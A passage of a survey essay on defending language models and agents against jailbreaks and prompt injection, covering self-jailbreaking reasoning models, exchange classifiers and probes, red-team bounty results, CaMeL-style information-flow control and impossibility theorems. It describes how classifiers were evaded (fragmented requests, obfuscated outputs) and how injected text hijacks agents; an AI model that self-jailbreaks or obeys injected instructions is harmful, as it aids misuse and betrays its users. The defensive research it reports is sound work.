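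The models could still recognise harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. Three of the models, when asked to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, were right 95–99% of the time. These models usually recognised the harm but failed to act on it, so recognition alone is not enough.

Measurements inside the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 point to a cause similar to the one Ball and colleagues found. Yong and Bach tracked two directions in the model's activations, one for willingness to comply and one for perceived harmfulness. Across 102 hand-checked cases, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, keeping the earlier reasoning unchanged, the scores barely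 changed (−0.2 and 0.1). Artificially raising perceived harmfulness just after a self-jailbreaking sentence led to more refusals.

They also tested a remedy that resembles deliberative alignment. They retrained the model from its original starting point on the same 1,000 reasoning problems, plus a few examples of reasoning about safety based on AI companies' usage policies. Fifty of these examples were enough for the model to refuse more than 95% of harmful requests on two benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics and science questions. This suggests that the problem was what the model had learned to reason about.

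About 37% of the repaired model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking in the chain of thought, but the model's tendency to comply had weakened, and it refused anyway. The two benchmarks also measure refusal of openly harmful requests, which is easier than recognising a harmful purpose spread across several innocent-looking steps.

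## The view that checking whole exchanges makes attacks costly enough

Developers can use a separate classifier to judge where a conversation is leading, rather than relying on the model alone. Classifiers also make mistakes. People who favour them generally accept that some attackers will get through, but argue that a defence is good enough if breaking it is slow, expensive and likely to attract attention. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar attitude to AI risk in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero, but that the right choices can make them very small.

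This claim is about practical security, so a proof that no filter can catch everything would not refute it. Whether the claim holds depends on how much effort a successful attack takes and how long the attack keeps working.

### What separate checks missed

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers checked the prompt and the answer separately. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, although this version also refused many more harmless requests than its successor. The researchers traced one apparent success to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

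In later tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that worked. Reconstruction attacks scatter fragments of a harmful request through otherwise harmless text, so the input classifier does not flag it, and the model puts the request back together. Output obfuscation gets the model to disguise its answer, which may then make sense only when read alongside the prompt. Sharma and colleagues had foreseen obfuscation and trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code, but an attacker who also fragments the request can get past that check.

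Both attacks rely on composition within a single conversation. The harm comes from the combination of the prompt and the answer, and neither classifier received both.

### The exchange classifier

An exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier rechecks the prompt and the answer so far with each new batch of tokens. If the model reassembles a fragmented request while answering, the classifier can recognise the request even if it missed it in the prompt. A disguised answer is also easier to identify alongside the prompt that asked for the disguise.

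Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with their own version of the older one by paying people to attack both. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of expected details, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as much as an unguarded model's. An attack that got passing answers to more than five questions counted as a *high-risk vulnerability*.

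Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system (0.019 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.009 per thousand). Four of the 13 got the older system to answer all eight questions, and the participants who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight, and it took 100 hours.

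These counts are too small to establish that the rate fell by half. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would still be a 25% chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

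### Making the check cheap

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older pair because it used a larger model to check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute with a *two-stage cascade*, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because they only lead to a second check.

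Suppose that one check by the larger classifier costs 1 unit. The small classifier costs about a third of that, and it passed on about 10% of exchanges. The average cost per exchange is then

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. With newer models and better engineering as well, the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Further savings had to come mainly from the stage that reads everything.

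For that stage, the researchers turned to a *linear probe*, which reuses the activations that the guarded model computes anyway. At each token *t* it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · ψₜ + *b*),

where ψₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *W* and *b* are learned weights, and σ turns any number into a probability. In the researchers' worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

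Training the probe was less simple, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless passage and only one of them turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared passage. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's raw score (the number that goes into σ) over 16 tokens to get *z*ₜ, and weighted the error at each token by

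*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ).

A token with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe incurs almost no penalty for rating a harmless opening as harmless, but a heavy one for a confident false alarm.

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of the harmful ones, nearly matching the larger external classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The test used only attackers whose work was not in the training data, but the attackers in that data may have used similar methods. This matters because the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained for a related task often failed on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak.

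The probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the external classifier. The system then scores those exchanges with a weighted average, giving 0.55 to the probe's score and 0.45 to the classifier's. Since the probe uses almost no compute, average compute falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the original amount.

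| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

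Participants spent over 1,700 hours attacking the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions. The researchers measured the 0.05% refusal rate, or one request in 2,000, during a month-long trial on real traffic.

The evidence looks stronger when we combine the three systems that use exchange classifiers, which together had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as easy to break as the older system, a result at least this favourable would occur only about one time in 22. But the campaigns differed, because Anthropic raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, replaced half the questions and gave later participants sample questions with their marking schemes. The last change probably helped the attackers.

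No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions. According to a footnote, however, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's clean record in the same kind of programme therefore doesn't show whether it would withstand better-equipped attackers.

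### How much ability a model loses under attack

A jailbreak can also make the model less capable, which reduces what the attacker gains. A model that has to decode a disguised request and disguise its answer has more chances to make mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Guessing would score 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

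Four months later, another Anthropic team found that stronger models lose much less performance when jailbroken (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). They ran 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks of biology and other science. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of putting the question and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average. Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%.

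This is partly because stronger models can decode disguises that defeat weaker ones. Performance still fell more on tasks that require reasoning than on tasks that require recall. In a preliminary test on a task for AI agents, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training performed 40% worse on average, so attacks may still disrupt long tasks. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss of ability when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

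They also tested an automated attack that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in February 2026. It evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced the models' performance by less than 5%.

### How long experts need

AISI employs specialists to break the safeguards of leading models and reports what they find to the developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team said the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models (Davies, 2025).

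The protection was uneven. Davies reported that attacks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, so Davies credits the gains to engineering work on safeguards. This counts against the view that models will resist attacks better as their judgement improves, at least if capability scores are a fair guide to judgement.

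Later figures show large differences between companies. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and Grok for $24 in its weakest domain.

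Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance of getting help with chemical weapons was 1.4% per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. One success is far from a universal jailbreak, and someone who makes 50 attempts gives the provider many chances to notice.

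These figures support the claim that good safeguards make an attack take considerably more work. Whether the extra work is enough to prevent an attack depends on the attacker. Needing seven hours of an expert's time would stop most people who act on impulse or lack the skill, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily supply it.

### Whether attackers pay once or every time

Dullien's objection to defences that block one exploit technique at a time was that an attacker may need to find a replacement only once. The same could be true of a jailbreak. If finding one costs *F*, each use costs *v*, and it works *n* times before it stops working, the average cost per use is

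*F*/*n* + *v*.

If *F* is $14,000, then leaving *v* aside, a jailbreak costs $14,000 per use if it works once and $14 per use if it works a thousand times. The person who finds it can also share it, so later users need neither the money nor the skill. Hours of expert time therefore measure only *F*.

Providers can respond by keeping *n* small. Dullien considered a target that stays the same, but a company that hosts a model can change it for every user at once, which Jackson's maintainers could not do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. This does not work for open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep using it unchanged.

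A fix is more useful if it also blocks variations of the attack, which OpenAI's fixes for Kang and colleagues' prompts did not. Anthropic's method is better suited to this because developers can revise the list of restricted content and retrain the classifier on new examples. AISI's experts have needed more time to find jailbreaks, which suggests that new ones do become harder to find, although Davies's figures cover only some models and mainly one kind of harm.

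The company also has to find out about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one, and malicious users have no reason to. Classifiers give the company some evidence of attacks, since an attacker normally fails many times before succeeding. To exclude participants who were not really attacking, Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from accounts that the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time. That threshold is a hundred times the rate at which the final system blocked ordinary traffic, 0.05%. An account blocked that often is easy to pick out, and the company can close it.

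Closing accounts mainly raises *F*, because the repeated failures happen while someone is developing an attack. Someone who obtains a finished jailbreak may never be flagged, because a working jailbreak is one the classifier misses. Attackers can also spread their attempts across many accounts, which makes each account look more ordinary. A provider might still catch them by comparing conversations, but the exchange classifier judges each conversation separately.

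So how easily others can reuse a jailbreak matters as much as how long it took to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a system that grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

### The November 2026 release pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

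In January, Cunningham and colleagues had described their system as a practical and effective safeguard. The two statements are compatible, because a successful attack is worth more against a more capable model. Zhu and colleagues' evidence suggests that such a model also loses less of its ability under attack. A safeguard that costs $14,000 to break may therefore be adequate for one model and inadequate for its successor. The pause is evidence against the idea that exchange classifiers have solved the problem, but it is also what the view requires of a developer whose safeguards have not kept up with its models.

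Anthropic set that standard for itself. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or how much stronger they should become as models improve. How hard an attack is also depends on other companies' safeguards, because if several models can give the same dangerous help, an attacker will probably choose the one that is easiest to break.

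## The view that limits belong outside the model

The programmer Simon Willison considers even occasional failures by safety training and classifiers unacceptable when the threat is prompt injection. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. On this view, developers should assume that an attacker can make the model output anything and rely on ordinary program code to decide which outputs take effect.

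The view applies mainly to agents, since a chatbot that only writes text has few actions to restrict. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C doubts that they can fix a language model, and recommends limiting its actions with safeguards that don't involve a model. One simple rule is that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that its owner would let the stranger use.

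### Why a model may not separate instructions from data

In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier compares language models to the old telephone network. In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as people's voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but callers could still imitate them. The problem ended only when a new system moved the control signals to a separate channel. Schneier thinks nobody can yet make this separation in language models, which are useful precisely because the text they read changes what they do.

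Developers try to mark the source of text by wrapping each passage in *role tags*, which label it as coming from the system's designers, the user, a tool or the model itself. They also train the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), Schneier and Barath Raghavan object that attackers can imitate such markers or claim a higher priority.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how much role tags affect what happens inside a model. They put identical passages of web text inside each of five role tags and trained a linear probe to identify the tag from the model's activations. Because the text was the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probe to a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and measured how strongly it identified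 the model's own reasoning as reasoning.

| Tags around the reasoning text | Average score as reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Tags marking it as the user's | 85% |

The style of the text almost entirely determined its role inside the model, and the tags made hardly any difference. The same happened in each of four models with text from 200 real conversations. Users' messages tagged as tool output still scored 76–88% as user text and at most 20% as tool output.

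These scores also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the injected command stayed the same while the surrounding text varied. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command scored lowest as user text and 70% in the group where it scored highest. Ye and colleagues conclude that models that resist injection have mostly memorised known attacks and do not reliably track where text comes from.

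The probe results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may track sources better. In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich says that leading models have become much harder to inject, though perhaps not hard enough for highly sensitive uses. Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that nobody knows whether a model immune to prompt injection is possible. Even if one is, the case for outside limits holds for now because no developer can currently guarantee a model's resistance.

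### How CaMeL works

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich published in 2025. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged language model plans the work and never reads outside material, while a quarantined one reads that material but has no tools.

This protects the plan but not the data. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes may get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker. Data-oriented attacks on ordinary software had a similar effect.

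CaMeL therefore adds labels and checks:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before the system fetches any outside data.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step has to extract something from an email or a web page, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores the answer as a value. The privileged model never reads it.
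3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from others keeps a record of where they came from.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Willison illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder.

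| Step in the plan | Label on the result | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the last email | untrusted, since an outsider may have written it | always allow |
| Extract Bob's address with the quarantined model | untrusted, since it comes from the email | no tool call to check |
| Send the reminder to that address | none needed | allow if the user already trusts the address, otherwise ask the user |

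Hidden text in the email cannot add a step to this plan. It can change the address, but the policy then stops the message or asks the user about it.

The plan also gives the system an intended machine in Dullien's sense, which a general-purpose assistant lacks. The plan covers only one task, but it is a program, so the interpreter can enforce it exactly.

### Results and the cost in completed tasks

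Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals in four simulated settings, including banking and office work. The CaMeL paper says its approach "effectively solves" the benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL eliminates nearly all attacks with comparable task performance.

Later comparisons confirm CaMeL's security but report a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the released CaMeL code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59, with slightly weaker security. *Kairos* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. Both comparisons come from developers of rival systems, and the adapter may have lowered CaMeL's score, so 29 of 97 is probably not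 a fair estimate of what a carefully adapted version could do.

Some loss of capability is inherent in the design. The privileged model has to write code to handle data it has not read, so it needs an exact description of what every tool returns. It also cannot plan for a task whose steps are in the untrusted data, such as "do whatever the client asks for in this email".

Planning ahead is hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. With leading models, the system kept up to 57% of normal performance on a benchmark of computer tasks.

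Kairos moves enforcement to the boundary where the agent's actions reach the outside world. On a set of open-ended tasks, attacks on the protected agent succeeded 1.7% of the time, compared with a reported 37.8% for an unprotected agent. The protected agent completed 51.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.3% without protection, but only 37.1% of users' tasks during an attack, compared with 55.5%.

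### When several protected agents work together

CaMeL was designed for one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that its guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. In the paper's example, a coordinating agent gets data from a database agent and passes a summary to a messaging agent. The first two treat the database contents as untrusted, but the messaging agent receives the summary as part of its instructions, which it trusts. A command hidden in the database can then add a step to the messaging agent's plan, even though each agent has followed its own rules.

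The researchers also proved that in any system with at least one source of untrusted data and multiple agents that can freely pass results to each other, some user request will let untrusted data influence an agent's plan.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two communication channels. One carries instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output, and the other carries data that the receiving planner cannot read. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacks on each of five models.

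| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past individual CaMeL crossed between agents in this way.

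On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, individual CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These losses may therefore keep shrinking as models get better at planning and writing code.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, so its results can't show whether CaMeL works. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that score as immunity, because in a large test, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a way to test the outside limits separately, by inserting the harmful tool call directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the model. The outcome then depended mainly on the enforcement code. In interactive use, that system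 reduced performance by 8.6 percentage points.

### A tool that reads secrets and a tool that sends messages

CompGuard, a defence for agents that write and maintain software, deals with combinations of permitted steps. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, start from two ordinary tools. One checks configuration files, which often contain passwords, and writes a report to a temporary file, but has no network access. The other sends a summary from a file to a team's web address, but may not open files that contain credentials. A reviewer who examines each tool separately can reasonably approve both, but an agent that runs the first and then the second can send the passwords to an outsider.

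Shah and Kathrotia compare this to return-oriented programming. The agent connects the two tools through a shared file, though neither tool contains malicious code or calls the other.

CompGuard is built on the assumption that an attacker may be influencing the model. Each tool must declare in advance which files, settings and network addresses it needs, and the agent receives permission for only one tool at a time. When the tool finishes, CompGuard shuts down its process, so data can reach the next tool only through files, settings or the conversation, all of which CompGuard tracks. It labels passwords and similar values as confidential, along with anything derived from them. CompGuard allows an outgoing message only if the user asked for an external report, the contents do not derive from confidential data, and the tool declared the destination. In the two-tool example, the report derives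 from passwords, so CompGuard labels it confidential and blocks the message.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces many of these limits. A harmless-looking command can start another program, and a check on the command's wording would miss what that program does. When Shah and Kathrotia tried filtering only the wording, the average success rate across eight types of attack fell from 79.6% to 66.9%. The rate for one type rose slightly because the agent rewrote blocked commands until they passed.

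The full CompGuard system was tested on 560 tasks, 360 of them attacks and 200 ordinary work. Without protection, three successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash carried out between 72.9% and 84.5% of the attacks, and the newest version carried out the most. With CompGuard, none of them carried out more than 0.8%.

The agent also solved 98 of 100 ordinary developer tasks with CompGuard, compared with 91 without it, because the limits stopped it from wasting turns on actions outside the task. The attacks and the developer tasks used the same 32 tools, so CompGuard could not have achieved these results by banning particular tools.

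Five scanners that examine tools one at a time flagged none of the 32. Each tool was harmless by itself, so flagging any of them would have been a false alarm.

Shah and Kathrotia built both the benchmark and the defence, and the attacks are mostly the kinds of chain that CompGuard tracks. An independent test by attackers who had studied CompGuard would be stronger evidence.

### Why a flow rule can survive composition

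*Information-flow control* means labelling data by sensitivity or trust and enforcing rules on where labelled data may go. CaMeL, ChainCaps and CompGuard all use it. A simplified version shows why it can work where checks on single steps fail. Let ℓ(*x*) be 1 if a value *x* is confidential and 0 if it is not. Whenever an operation *f* combines values, the result gets the highest label among them:

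ℓ(*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ)) = max(ℓ(*x*₁), …, ℓ(*x*ₖ)).

The system lets a value leave only if its label is 0.

Every secret starts with the label 1. If every value derived from a secret has the label 1 so far, then so does anything the next operation derives from those values, because the maximum cannot fall below 1. By induction, this remains true after any number of operations in any order, so no chain can send out a value derived from a secret. The proof does not require a list of dangerous combinations or any knowledge of what *f* does.

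The step-by-step check on the string machine lacked part of a value's history. A label carries that part forward, so the check before sending has the information it needs even though it still examines a single step.

The proof assumes that the system tracks every route by which one value can affect another. The agents in Peters-Gill and colleagues' example broke this assumption when they passed untrusted data as an instruction, which removed its label. Implicit flows, such as the one through the string machine's BRANCH, also break it if untracked. Foerster and colleagues found a related weakness they call *branch steering*. An attacker who controls part of a web page cannot add steps to the plan, but may trick the model that reads the screen into choosing a bad branch, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. A policy can easily restrict "send email" but not "click here",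 which has no fixed meaning. CompGuard does not cover leaks through timing.

Labels also spread to everything derived from the labelled data. If a configuration file contains one password and fifty harmless settings, labelling the whole file confidential makes anything derived from the harmless settings confidential too. CompGuard wrongly blocked 10% of ordinary developer tasks when it labelled whole files and 2% when it labelled individual settings. Any useful system also needs a way to remove labels, since a company may want to publish a total computed from confidential figures. Deciding when that is safe takes judgement, and the proof does not cover that decision.

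A check before each call is also unsuited to some rules. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to be resolved or passed on before an agent finishes. No single call breaks this rule, because the agent breaks it by failing to act. Their system converts a CaMeL plan into a finite-state machine and checks every path through it before the agent runs any tool. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample, which the privileged model can use to repair the plan. The method assumes a loop might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

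### What these guarantees leave uncovered

Flow rules govern where information comes from and where it goes, but not what it means. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and the model answers from knowledge stored in its weights, it breaks no flow rule, because the answer draws on no confidential file and goes only to the person who asked. The weights do not store the model's knowledge of chemistry as separate values that a developer could label as dangerous. Limits on actions therefore cannot replace refusals or classifiers when the text itself is harmful.

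Text can also mislead the user without triggering a forbidden action. In David C's example of a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV, CaMeL would stop the CV from making the agent send email or open other files. But the quarantined model could still give the applicant an undeserved score, because the recruiter asked for a score based on the CV. The label can show the recruiter that the score comes from untrusted text, but every applicant's score would carry the same label, so it would not show which one was manipulated.

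The guarantee also depends on the quality of the policy. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the rules, and that people who get too many approval requests may start agreeing to all of them. Willison finds such policies hard to think through, even with two decades of experience in application security. ChainCaps blocked far fewer attacks when its tool descriptions were naive. Nikolaou and colleagues use a language model to help translate written requirements into formal rules. Ordinary code then rejects malformed rules, but it cannot check whether a well-formed rule expresses what the user meant.

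These systems mostly protect users from other people. CaMeL builds its plan from the user's request because it trusts the user, and CompGuard trusts the developer using it. Policies can still restrict a malicious user, for instance by preventing a bank's agent from paying money out of someone else's account. But the systems are built to carry out the user's instructions, so they do little to stop a user from misusing access that the policy grants or extracting dangerous knowledge from the model.

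## What the impossibility proofs show

Researchers have proved several theorems that seem to rule out reliable constraints on language models. Each theorem depends on assumptions that real models and attackers may not satisfy. If the theorems did apply to real systems without qualification, classifiers and safety training could at best delay an attacker. Computer security has similar results, decades older, about connecting secure systems and monitoring programs as they run.

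### When secure parts form an insecure whole

Spera's proof that two safe agents can be unsafe together has a predecessor in work on *noninterference*. A system has this property if nothing done by users with access to secrets affects what other users observe. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), Daryl McCullough asked whether such properties survive when systems are connected.

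Two components that are each secure alone can leak a secret when connected. For example, component A sends a random bit over a private line, receives a bit back, and publishes 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. If whoever returns the bit chose it in advance, the published result is random and reveals nothing about it. Component B holds a secret bit and publishes nothing. It returns the bit it receives if its secret is 0, and the opposite bit if its secret is 1. When someone connects the two, A publishes B's secret.

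The leak depends on feedback, because B's reply uses something that A sent earlier. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference carries over when there is no feedback. It also gave a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves noninterference. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) compared several related properties. Four of them carried over when one system only passed its output to another, but only two were certain to survive feedback.

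Some stricter properties always carry over from the parts to the whole system. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which holds for any group of connected systems if it holds for each of them. So the older theory does not show that composition breaks every constraint. Designers have to choose constraints that still hold under composition, such as the labelling rules in CaMeL and ChainCaps.

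### What a step-by-step monitor can enforce

McLean also points out that removing some of a system's behaviour can make it less secure. Suppose a program holds a secret letter and prints a random letter regardless of the secret. Someone then removes every run in which the two letters differ. Each remaining run was acceptable before, but the printed letter now reveals the secret. Whether a program leaks therefore depends on what else it could have done, so nobody can tell from a single run.

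Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, used this point in a theorem about monitors. *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it when it is about to break a policy. Unlike the check on the string machine, this monitor can remember everything the program has done so far. It cannot know what the program will do later or what it might have done instead. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a *safety property*, which means that it meets three conditions:

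- Each run passes or fails by itself, whatever other runs are possible.
- Once a partial run has failed, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every run that fails does so after a finite number of steps.

"The program never sends a message after reading a file" meets all three conditions. Secrecy fails the first. A promise that every user will eventually get a turn fails the third, because a program that has kept someone waiting could still serve them later.

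A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy that guarantees secrecy. This is a *conservative approximation*, which lets no violation through but also stops some harmless runs. The rule about messages and files can serve as one, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. Schneider notes that the extreme case is a policy that permits nothing.

"The model never prints a forbidden text" is also a safety property, so Schneider's theorem does not rule out enforcing it with a filter. But the filter has to recognise forbidden text when it appears, and the newer theorems concern whether a filter can do this.

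### Programs that no algorithm can judge

*Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) defines a filter as a function that lets a string through if it belongs to a set *P* of permitted strings, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted string such as a refusal. *P* can be defined by the form of the text, such as whether it contains a certain word (a *syntactic* filter), or by what the text means (a *semantic* filter). Most rules for language models are semantic, and Glukhov and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce them perfectly.

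The first argument uses Rice's theorem, from 1953, which concerns Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. Suppose we divide all the behaviours such machines can have into permitted and forbidden ones, with at least one of each. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for every machine, given its description, whether its behaviour is permitted.

If a perfect detector of harmful programs existed, it could be used to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. For any program A, we can write a new program that first simulates A harmlessly and then, if A finishes, does something harmful. The detector would flag the new program if and only if A finishes, so it would tell us whether A halts.

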